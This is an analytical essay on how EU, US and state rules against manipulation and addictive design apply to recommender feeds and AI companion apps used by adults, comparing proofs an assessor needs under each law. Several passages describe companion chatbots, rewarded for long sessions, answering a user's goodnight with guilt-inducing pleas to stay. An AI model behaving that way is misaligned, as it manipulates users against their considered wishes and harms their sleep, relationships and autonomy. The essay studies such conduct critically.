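# Applying manipulation standards to recommender and companion systems for adults

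## Why rules against manipulation are harder to apply to adults

Laws and company policies in many places forbid digital services to manipulate users, exploit their vulnerability or encourage compulsive use. Many of these rules were written to protect children, and others were written on the assumption that adults can look after themselves. The assessor who applies them to a product that adults use may be a regulator, an outside auditor or a reviewer on the provider's staff.

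A recommender system, such as the feeds of TikTok and YouTube, is software that chooses and orders what each user sees by making predictions from their past behaviour. A companion system is a conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some, such as Replika, are sold for that purpose, but people also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT this way. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites a Pew survey in which 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. It also cites British findings that people who seek emotional support from AI mostly use general chatbots, and only 5% use one marketed for companionship.

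### How each system adapts to one person

A feed's software estimates how likely a user is to click, comment on or keep watching each post or video it could show, and puts those with the highest estimates at the top. It then records what the user does and uses that record to make the next estimates. These responses are forms of engagement, meaning measured use of a service. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains why almost every platform ranks this way. A company may care most about revenue or about keeping users happy enough to return next year, but nobody has a good way to measure how one video affects either. Companies can measure clicks and watch time immediately for every item, so they use those measures instead.

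A companion adapts at two stages. During training, people judge sample replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This shapes how the companion talks to every user. During use, the product can store what one person has told it and adjust its tone and content to suit them. A companion also writes its own messages, each in reply to what one user has just typed, whereas a feed mostly selects among things that other people made.

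Advertising gives a provider a reason to increase engagement, since more time in the app leaves room for more ads. Meta (2025) told investors that its recommendation systems had led to 5% more time spent on Facebook and 10% more on Threads in a single quarter. A year later, Meta (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26%. A provider that sells subscriptions pays for the computing power used in an extra hour of conversation and earns nothing directly from it. But a subscriber who stops opening the app will probably cancel, so the provider gains when users become attached and return regularly.

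None of this amounts to manipulation on its own. Meta attributed the extra time to better and more relevant content, and better videos would hold people for longer. But higher engagement does not always mean higher satisfaction. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets an engagement-based algorithm selected for them.

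### What counts as manipulation

Two small cases are enough to test the main definitions. In the first, a woman who meant to be asleep by midnight is still watching a video app at half past. As soon as one clip ends, the app starts the clip its ranking predicts she will watch longest. In the second, a man types goodnight to his companion app, and the app replies that it is sad to see him go.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert only if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what moved them.

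Viewers can see autoplay start the next clip, but they cannot easily discover which of their habits the ranking relies on to pick it. Whether the influence is hidden therefore depends on whether the assessor takes it to be the autoplay or the ranking. Autoplay looks similar to a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Susser and colleagues consider that arrangement plausibly manipulative because its effect on diners escapes notice, even though the food is in plain view.

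The sad goodbye is harder for their account to explain, because the appeal to guilt is explicit. They answer that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at the hidden kind, because people who see the tactic can allow for it. That seems too quick, since people often recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) makes a related objection, that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss but commonly count as manipulation.

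One solution is to test whether the system's purpose is hidden, rather than its tactic. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. The goodbye would count as manipulation if training had rewarded longer sessions and the man took the message for affection, but not if he knew the app was meant to prolong sessions and stayed anyway because he felt guilty.

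In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Robert Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should fit the situation. Manipulation, on his account, is an attempt to make them fall short of these standards. His 2025 "Mistake Account" also covers pressure, which he thinks works when the target acts against their own better judgement (akratically). The encyclopedia leaves open whether this claim about pressure is convincing.

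If manipulation means leading someone into a mistake, a companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye is manipulative, because the guilt is misplaced if closing an app hurts nobody. A feed manipulates a woman who thinks she should be asleep if it works by drawing her into that lapse. It doesn't manipulate her neighbour, who is on holiday and enjoying the same clip at the same hour, because the neighbour is making no mistake. The same design can therefore be manipulative for one user and not for another. That may well be correct, but it makes a product with millions of users harder to inspect.

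Both accounts also assume that the manipulator intends something, but quite possibly nobody at the company wrote the goodbye or asked for it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses manipulation that designers never intended and breaks the concept of manipulation into four parts.

- **Incentive.** An incentive exists if influencing the person raises the reward the system receives in training. A feed that scores well by increasing watch time can have one. The companion has one if its developer rewards long sessions, but it may equally have picked up tearful goodbyes from novels in its training text.
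- **Intent.** The behaviour has to look like planning towards an objective, as opposed to a fluke. Carroll and colleagues make no claim here about machine minds. A ranking that only picks the next clip plans very little, though a company that keeps retraining it and retains the most profitable version may get the same result.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is high for the feed's selection and low for the wording of the goodbye.
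- **Harm.** Measuring it requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. For the feed that could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app, and each choice may give a different answer.

Carroll and colleagues do not claim to have combined incentives, intent, harm and covertness into an agreed definition of manipulation. A system can have an incentive without acting on it, nobody has settled how to measure intent, and judgements of harm depend on values. They think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats it as a good proxy that sometimes misleads, and the goodbye example suggests that this caution is right.

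An assessor can use what these accounts have in common to define manipulation as influencing people by bypassing their decision-making or exploiting weaknesses in it, instead of giving them reasons. Under this definition, secrecy and incentive are evidence of manipulation. Harm is a separate matter, since people can manipulate someone for that person's own good.

An influence exploits a person's weakness if it relies on that weakness and would fail or lose much of its force without it. A reminder that a viewer sets for herself to stop watching at midnight also concerns a weakness, her tendency to watch one more clip, but it helps her correct it.

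### Persuasion and heavy use

Carroll and colleagues define persuasion as influence that a person is aware of and meaningfully assents to. Susser and colleagues also require that it offer reasons the person can think about and evaluate. A companion that reminds a user of the early shift he mentioned and suggests ending the conversation is persuading him under either definition. Appealing to emotion does not by itself make influence manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking appeal to fear and may contain no new information, yet few people would call them manipulative. People can also ask to be influenced, for example by asking a feed to push them towards more mathematics.

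Compulsive use, which continues against a person's own considered wish to stop or cut down, also needs to be distinguished from heavy use. A housebound man who watches six hours of video a day, and on reflection would choose to do so again, is a heavy user. A nurse who watches for forty minutes every night after resolving to stop may be a compulsive one. Ranking them by hours watched would wrongly place the man as the more compulsive user. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms ask people how much time they would like to spend next month and have the recommender take account of the answer. They also acknowledge that a platform may profit from ignoring it.

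This distinction also complicates estimates of harm. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports the European Commission's estimate that its proposed consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time. Time spent hunting for a cancel button is lost by any standard, but an evening of video is lost only if the viewer would rather have spent it on something else.

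Compulsive use doesn't prove manipulation either. The nurse's habit may have more to do with night shifts than with the app. Manipulation can also happen without compulsive use, since a manipulative message may take two minutes of its reader's time and never lead to a habit.

### What age settles for children

Child protection rules can avoid much of this difficulty because they depend on age. Age is hard to check online, but once a service knows that a user is fourteen, nobody has to examine that user's judgement, loneliness or considered wishes. Legislators rely heavily on this distinction. Of the 16 American states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, JCOTS counts ten with specific provisions for minors. It attributes part of that focus to a White House order that discouraged state AI laws but exempted child safety. The Digital Fairness Act proposal also treats minors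 differently in places. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), it would ban gambling tactics aimed at minors, while users in general would get an option to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling.

JCOTS found documented emotional and relational harms in adults as well as minors, but little evidence so far that could establish cause across a whole population. At eighteen, however, the law begins to presume that people are competent to run their own lives, even badly, so a rule that takes away something an adult has chosen needs a better justification than that the choice is bad for them. Some adults want what harms them. For example, a man may prefer his AI companion to his friends, see fewer of them each year, and sincerely say that he is happier.

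Adults also differ in what they are vulnerable to, and each adult's vulnerabilities change over time. Some weaknesses are nearly universal, but Susser and colleagues point out that people also have particular fears, hopes and money troubles that a system can detect and use. Many of these involve situational vulnerability, a heightened susceptibility that comes from circumstances such as grief, debt, exhaustion or loneliness and may pass. A woman who laughs at a companion system's sad goodbye in March may stay up talking to it in June, after her husband has died. The provider would have to monitor her closely to notice the change, and it could use what it inferred to sell to her as well as to protect her.

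Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, would stop sorting adults in this way. They argue that the provider's advantage in power and information exposes every consumer, a view known as structural vulnerability, and they want protection regardless of age. They add that rules about single decisions miss designs that wear people down and shift their goals over months. This gap affects both test cases, because one more clip or one delayed goodnight is trivial by itself. But if every adult counts as vulnerable, an assessor can no longer use the category to identify who is most at risk. Their approach also rests partly on the claim that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy, which only empirical testing can settle, according to *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues.

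### What an assessor may have to show

To find that a product breaks a rule, an assessor may have to show four things:

1. The rule covers this adult and this product.
2. The adult, or a group the adult belongs to, is vulnerable in the sense the rule uses.
3. The provider's system used a tactic of the kind the rule forbids.
4. The tactic distorted the person's behaviour or did harm.

Few of these points can be assumed when the user is an adult. The same transcript of a sad goodbye may quickly settle the third point without helping to settle the second or fourth.

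Some rules would require assessors to prove less. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a proposed blacklist of deceptive designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. If this became law, an assessor would need to show only that the law applies and that the trader used a listed design. Albert and colleagues would keep more of the requirements but make the trader prove that its design does not exploit consumers' vulnerability. Under a rule that keeps all four requirements, the assessor of the companion app would need the transcript, evidence about the man who received the message, and a way to find out what he would have done if the app had simply wished him goodnight.

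## What EU law requires an assessor to prove

Three EU laws already restrict the manipulation of adults. The AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 governs how businesses treat consumers, and the Digital Services Act regulates online platforms. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive. The laws overlap, and an assessor can often choose which to apply. That choice largely determines how much evidence about vulnerability, tactics and effects the assessor needs.

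### The AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. A company that breaches it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Modern feeds and companions are both AI systems, so coverage is rarely in dispute. The assessor then has to establish all of the following:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
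2. The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An assessor does not have to prove that the adult was vulnerable. In its guidelines of February 2025, the Commission reads the word "purposefully" loosely enough that the ban can also cover manipulation that a model picks up in training without anyone intending it. One of its examples is a wellbeing chatbot that pushes users into dangerous exercise. The chatbot breaches the ban if some users will foreseeably follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, even if its provider did not intend this. The guidelines do not bind courts, but regulators are likely to start from them.

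The tactic doesn't have to be hidden either. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. A companion app's sad goodbye can therefore qualify even if the user knows it is meant to make him feel guilty.

Because an assessor can prove either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, a company memo about stopping users from leaving could replace some of the experimental evidence on distortion. The assessor would still need evidence of harm. The Commission's guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and list factors such as severity, duration, reversibility and the number of people affected. Harm can also build up over time.

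A companion trained with rewards for long sessions might answer every goodnight with a plea to stay. This technique is probably manipulative in the Commission's sense. The assessor can demonstrate distortion if users who receive the plea stay appreciably longer than users who receive a plain goodnight. But going to bed twenty minutes late is not significant harm, and most users on most nights will suffer nothing worse.

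A case built on one user's history over several months would be stronger. If he now sleeps four hours a night, has stopped seeing friends and is missing work, and the pleas contributed to this, the accumulated harm could be enough. The guidelines give a similar example of a companionship app that uses emotional cues to make users attached, stimulates addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. By contrast, the Commission regards a human-like and engaging companion as lawful if it does not manipulate people in ways likely to do them serious harm.

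Rare harm is harder to assess. If the pleas push one user in 10,000 into a serious crisis, an app with a million users would harm about 100 people, even though the risk to each user is tiny. Article 5(1)(a) refers to harm to groups as well as to individuals, which gives an assessor some basis for considering the whole user base, but the wording does not settle how likely the harm must be for any one person.

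Optimising a companion app for engagement would therefore probably not breach Article 5(1)(a) by itself. A breach becomes plausible if the app keeps pleading with users whose messages show dependence or crisis, because the provider can then foresee serious harm.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not mention an impaired ability to make an informed decision. It may be of limited use for adult users of companion systems, because the Commission's guidelines leave cases of ordinary loneliness to Article 5(1)(a).

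Critics of the Act have focused on how little it covers. In *Feedback to EU Commission Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the Act covers a narrow subset of dark patterns, which are interface or conversational designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, adds that legislators did not have relationships with conversational AI in mind when they wrote Article 5.

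### Consumer law and the average consumer

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require an assessor to prove any harm beyond the distorted decision. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum to the Digital Fairness Act, the directive covers conduct before, during and after a transaction, including conduct by traders outside the EU who target consumers inside it.

Under the directive's general clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and either materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour or is likely to. Professional diligence is roughly the care that consumers can expect from an honest trader in that business. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so leads to a transactional decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made.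 Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act defines material distortion in nearly the same way. Since likely distortion is enough, an assessor does not have to find a particular viewer whom the practice misled.

Buying a subscription is clearly a transactional decision, but it is less clear whether someone makes one by continuing to watch past midnight. The directive's definition covers decisions about whether and how to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right. The Commission's 2021 guidance interprets this to include continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. That interpretation helps the assessor, but a trader can contest it in court because the guidance isn't binding.

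The legal standard is the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A court applies this standard using its own judgement, and nobody has to survey actual consumers. Traders could argue that a circumspect adult would turn off autoplay.

The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this kind of argument in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided in November 2024. An Italian lender had offered customers personal loans together with insurance unrelated to the loan, and the Italian competition authority treated this as an aggressive practice. It was concerned about framing, because customers who saw the two products together might take them for a package, or think they had to buy the insurance to get the loan. An Italian court asked whether the law should still define the average consumer as a rational economic actor, given what psychologists have learned about how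 people decide.

The Court kept the reasonably circumspect consumer as the standard but accepted that cognitive biases can impair that consumer's decisions. It also held that offering the loan and insurance together was not automatically aggressive or unfair. An authority must show that, in the particular circumstances, the practice could materially distort a reasonably circumspect consumer's decision.

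For the video app, this means an assessor can argue that autoplay exploits people's tendency to accept defaults, but citing the psychology of defaults will not be enough. The assessor needs evidence that autoplay, as this app presents it, keeps reasonably careful adults watching when they would otherwise have stopped. The best evidence would be a hold-out test, which withholds autoplay from a randomly chosen group of users, but usually only the provider can run one.

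The sad goodbye may fit better under the directive's rules on aggressive practices. These cover undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over consumers to apply pressure that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A provider arguably has that kind of power over a man who has confided in its companion for months. The assessor would still have to show that the pressure was likely to significantly impair an average consumer's freedom of choice. If the practice affects a recognised vulnerable group in a way the provider could foresee, the assessor can instead judge its effect on an average member of that group.

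### Duties on platforms

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or operating interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 25(2) excludes practices that the consumer directive or EU data protection law already covers, and the consumer directive covers most of what a business does to its customers. Although the prohibition seems to suit a video feed, an assessor who relies on it may therefore spend much of the case arguing about which law applies.

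Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. Their providers must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that come from the service's design, operation or use. These include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing, and the Act's preamble mentions interface designs that may stimulate behavioural addiction. Providers must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, such as changing how their recommender systems work.

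The assessor then has to judge whether the provider did this work properly. If a platform's own tests showed that late-night autoplay left many people short of sleep, and the platform left sleep out of its risk assessment, that omission is evidence of a breach. The assessor does not need to know which viewers were vulnerable or prove that autoplay kept any particular viewer awake. The provider also has to produce the assessment and pay for an independent audit every year, so some evidence already exists when an investigation begins.

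The Commission has reached the preliminary view that three very large platforms, including TikTok, infringed the Act through addictive design. *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), calls this a turning point. The companies can reply before the Commission makes any decision, so the preliminary findings do not yet show how much evidence would survive a challenge in court.

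*Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act* (Mbioh, 2025) argues that the Act relies on a simple model of stimulus and response, giving too much weight to autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications and too little to the personal, social and structural causes of compulsive use. This objection would be a serious problem for an assessor who had to explain one nurse's sleepless nights. It matters less under Article 34, because a design can contribute to a risk across millions of people without being the main cause for each of them. It matters more under Article 35, because removing autoplay may reduce compulsive use very little.

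A standalone companion app will probably fall outside Articles 25, 34 and 35. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and disseminates it to the public, and a companion app normally keeps its conversations private. However, a chatbot built into a large social network can fall within the network's risk assessment, and one that searches the web might count as a search engine.

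### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply to both companion apps and feeds. The European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council have yet to take positions, and either could change the text. The Act would apply twelve months after entering into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers a short time to redesign interfaces across the whole consumer internet.

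*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 3(3) would make continuing to use a service a transactional decision. This would turn the Commission's non-binding 2021 interpretation into law. In the case of the woman watching after midnight, the trader could no longer argue that she had made no relevant decision. The assessor would still have to show that a practice distorted her decision to keep watching, so showing her one more clip would not be unlawful in itself.

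Article 10(1) would forbid traders to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or "likely to otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". It resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would not be limited to platforms or exclude practices that consumer law covers. The word "otherwise" could imply that manipulation counts only when it distorts economic behaviour, so an assessor would have to prove distortion every time. For a companion app, the assessor would also have to argue that the model's replies are part of how the trader operates its interface. That argument seems reasonable because such an app's interface is almost entirely conversation, but a provider could dispute it.

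An assessor does not have to prove distortion for the ten designs on the blacklist that accompanies Article 10. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, the list includes fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. The ban on repeated attempts probably would not cover a companion that pleads once with a user to stay when he says goodnight, but it might cover one that pleads four times, if ending a conversation counts as the relevant kind of decision.

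Article 17 deals with addictive design. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the term had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before this proposal and the KIDS Act, a September 2026 proposal to protect minors online. The Next Web (2026) describes the features covered as those designed to encourage compulsive use or reasonably foreseen to do so. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (rewards for using an app on consecutive days) and "certain AI interactions", and describes the standard as compulsive or excessive use.

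The fullest account of those AI interactions comes from press reports on a draft that leaked just before publication. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese summary of the reports, describes them as AI systems that simulate interpersonal relationships to encourage continued use. This would cover a companion that says it is sad to keep a user talking, but would not clearly cover a general chatbot that prolongs conversations by ending every answer with a question. An assessor should apply the wording of the published article, which may differ from the leak.

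Critics dispute whether letting adults turn these features off is enough. The Commission's KIDS Act proposal would go further for minors by requiring companions they can access to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency.

Article 17 would require much less proof than the AI Act. The assessor would have to show that users could not disable a feature, and that either it was designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use or the trader could reasonably have foreseen that it would. Article 5(4)(c) would then make the breach unfair without any inquiry into professional diligence or the average consumer. Article 29 would ban conduct that undermines compliance, which could include hiding the off switch or nagging users to turn the feature back on.

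ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that the Commission cites no clinical evidence that such features cause addiction, and that defining them by "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also classify books and television as addictive. The clinical objection is weaker than it sounds, because people can fail to stop when they want to without having a diagnosable disorder. However, the word "excessive" is a real problem. An assessor can investigate whether people use a product more than they want to, but if "excessive" means more than is good for them, the assessor would be using the law to judge how adults spend their time.

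Penalties would depend on who brings the case. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements with an EU dimension. When national authorities handle a cross-border case together, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable.

### How the rules compare

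The table sets each rule against what an assessor has to show about an adult user. The rows marked "proposed" are not yet law.

| Rule | Coverage | Vulnerability | Tactic | Distortion or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI systems on the EU market or in use there | Not required | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Material distortion, plus actual or reasonably likely significant harm |
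| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | AI systems on the EU market or in use there | Required: age, disability, or specific social or economic situation | Exploitation of that vulnerability | Material distortion, plus actual or reasonably likely significant harm |
| Consumer directive, general clause | Traders dealing with consumers | Only if the assessor uses the standard for vulnerable groups | Conduct below professional diligence | Actual or likely distortion of a transactional decision |
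| Consumer directive, aggressive practices | Traders dealing with consumers | Only if the assessor uses the standard for vulnerable groups | Harassment, coercion or undue influence | Likely significant impairment of free choice, leading to a different transactional decision |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, outside consumer and data protection law | Not required | Deceptive, manipulative or distorting interface | Impaired ability to decide freely; no separate harm |
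| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Not required for any individual | None; the breach is poor assessment or reduction of risk | Actual or foreseeable serious risk across users |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Traders with an online interface | Not required | Interface likely to deceive or manipulate | Likely distortion, at least where the assessor cannot show deception or manipulation |
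| Digital Fairness Act, blacklist (proposed) | Traders with an online interface | Not required | A listed design | Not required |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Services with addictive features | Not required | Feature meant or foreseeably likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use, with no off switch | No proof of an actual effect |

If the proposal passes, an assessor may be able to challenge the same autoplay feature under either Article 10 or Article 17. Article 10 requires more evidence than Article 17 but leads to a prohibition, while Article 17 mainly gives users a switch. Domínguez de Olazábal wants legislators to clarify how the articles relate, so that offering a switch is never a defence for manipulation.

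### Whether existing law is enough

Industry groups argue that the new law is unnecessary. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, attributes the problems to inconsistent and insufficient enforcement, not gaps in the law. It wants national authorities to have more money, technical expertise and staff. Apple, Google and TikTok also told the Commission that existing law addresses these harms. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* finds that this argument has "surface appeal", since Article 25 of the Digital Services Act already prohibits manipulative interfaces.

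The Commission's "Fitness Check" of consumer law, covering 2017 to 2023, partly supports the companies. It found that the consumer directive and two related laws remained relevant and that their broad principles worked across a varied market. But it also found gaps and legal uncertainty that significantly affected consumers and businesses. *Geplante EU-Regeln für gerechte digitale Märkte* (Hutmacher, Naderer et al., 2026), a set of comments by German researchers from before the proposal came out, also identified relevant gaps that the Act could close.

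Weak enforcement and weak law are hard to separate here. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive design, but blames part of the spread of such design on the complex legal assessments regulators must make to establish unfairness. After *Compass Banca*, an authority that objects to autoplay has to show its likely effect on careful adults, and the company holds the best evidence. More staff would help the authority analyse any experiment the company ran, but would not make the company run one. Albert and colleagues would shift the burden of proof to the business. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations, would do so once consumers signal possible misconduct, as it proposes in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

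Coverage is a separate problem that better enforcement would not solve. Articles 34 and 35 do not apply to a standalone companion app that is neither a platform nor a search engine. A regulator could use the AI Act against such an app, but only with evidence of significant harm. It could also use the consumer directive if a court agrees that staying in a conversation is a transactional decision.

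The expected savings favour the proposal, with some uncertainty. Eastmoney reports that the Commission estimates €88.4 billion in avoided consumer losses between 2025 and 2035, or roughly €8 billion a year, against annual compliance costs of €678 million. The savings figure excludes the value of lost time, so nobody has to decide which late-night viewing people regretted. However, the estimate covers the whole package, including subscription traps and hidden prices, so it cannot show that the rules on addictive features are worth their cost.

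According to the same report, the German government would rather amend the existing directive because it does not think the need for a regulation has been sufficiently proven. An amendment could easily classify continued use as a transactional decision or add practices to the blacklist, but it could not create the enforcement role the Commission wants. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, and a directive takes effect through 27 sets of national law.

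## What US law, Chinese law and developers' own rules require

The United States has no federal law aimed at manipulative AI systems. An assessor there would probably start with section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in most kinds of business and protects adults as well as children. Some states have added duties for companion systems, but their limits on manipulative design mostly protect minors. China now prohibits companion systems from emotionally manipulating users or inducing dependence, whatever the user's age.

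### The FTC's unfairness test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5. In a policy statement of 1980, the FTC explained that a practice is unfair if it causes an injury that meets three conditions:

1. The injury is substantial.
2. Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.
3. The practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Congress wrote these principles into the statute in 1994. According to an FTC speech on the history of the test, the agency had used its powers more loosely in the 1970s, which dismayed Congress.

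The assessor does not have to show that the user was vulnerable or that the company meant harm. Substantial injury is harder to prove when an adult has lost only time. The nurse who watches videos for forty minutes every night after resolving to stop loses about 240 hours a year but no money, because the app is free. According to the 1980 statement, substantial injury usually means lost money. Risks to health and safety may also count, but emotional harm ordinarily does not.

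The statement's footnotes help the assessor a little. A small harm can be substantial if it affects many people, and emotional effects might count in an extreme case with clear tangible injury. The FTC compares such a case to those covered by the law against debt collectors who harass people with late-night calls. Courts have also given some weight to lost time. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court counted the time and trouble people had spent recovering money that fraudsters took from their accounts. But they spent that time because of a financial loss, and the nurse has lost no money. Her assessor would do better to rely on her lost sleep, which is a health risk, and on the number of other users who also lose sleep.

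The company will argue that she could have avoided the injury by deleting the app. In its 1980 statement, the FTC says it does not second-guess consumers' choices but does stop sellers from creating or exploiting an obstacle to free choice. An app that hides the autoplay switch, or turns autoplay back on after each update, creates such an obstacle. If the switch is easy to find and she leaves autoplay on, the assessor has to argue that the compulsion itself is the obstacle, and the statement does not address compulsion.

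One example in the FTC's statement, a dance studio, resembles the companion app's sad goodbye. The studio used teams of salesmen to put emotional pressure on customers and would not let them leave the room until they signed a contract. The app also pressures someone who is trying to leave, but the man can close it whenever he likes and has signed nothing. The statement limits undue influence to "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury", and one plea to stay probably involves neither.

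The assessor must then weigh the injury against the benefits, including the enjoyment of viewers like the nurse's neighbour on holiday, and consider what a remedy would cost. Defining the practice narrowly helps, because personalised ranking as a whole has large benefits for millions of people, while restarting autoplay after a user has switched it off has almost none.

In a deception case, the FTC would not have to prove injury, but it would have to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. If a companion tells a man that it will be lonely all night, he may stay because he believes it. The provider would reply that reasonable adults know they are talking to software.

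### The Amazon Prime settlement

The FTC's case against Amazon was easier because adults had lost money. The agency alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in Prime, its subscription service, without their consent and knowingly made it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, which the FTC said included a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. Neither Amazon nor the two executives the FTC also sued admitted guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

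An unwanted charge of $43 is plainly an injury, even though the sum is small and many people would pay more to get 240 hours back. Amazon has records of who paid it, and the FTC did not have to ask whether those customers were vulnerable or whether, on reflection, they were glad to have Prime. The FTC also had internal documents in which staff called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

The settlement also requires Amazon to offer a clear button to decline Prime and bars it from labeling that button "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The label put mild pressure on people by making refusal look foolish, so the FTC can evidently restrict such wording when it leads to a payment.

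The civil penalty depended on a second law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which covers online subscriptions. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5 alone. With a free video app, the FTC would more likely order the company to change the design and seek fines only if the company broke the order. A companion sold by subscription is more exposed to fines, because if it pleads with a user who is trying to cancel, the assessor can argue that the provider has not offered the simple way to cancel that the Act requires.

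### The FTC's inquiries into AI companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. JCOTS quotes the agency's stated aims, which include learning how companies evaluate safety and how they limit harm to "children and teens". Adults were not the agency's main concern, though they might benefit from what it learns.

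The FTC opened a broader investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of news coverage, describes the subject as possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

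Nothing in these accounts limits the investigation to children, but they do not mention engagement or emotional reliance. An assessor therefore cannot yet infer that the FTC regards an adult's lost time as a substantial injury.

### State companion laws

State legislators have been much busier than Congress. JCOTS counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in 34 states in 2026. Many follow California's SB 243, passed in 2025, which came after a New York law on AI companions.

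New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. These duties apply to users of every age.

SB 243 gives minors more protection than adults, and so does Washington's House Bill 2225 of 2026. The table separates the main duties.

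| State measure | Users of every age | Minors only |
|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | Self-harm protocol; regular notice that the companion is not human | No separate duties |
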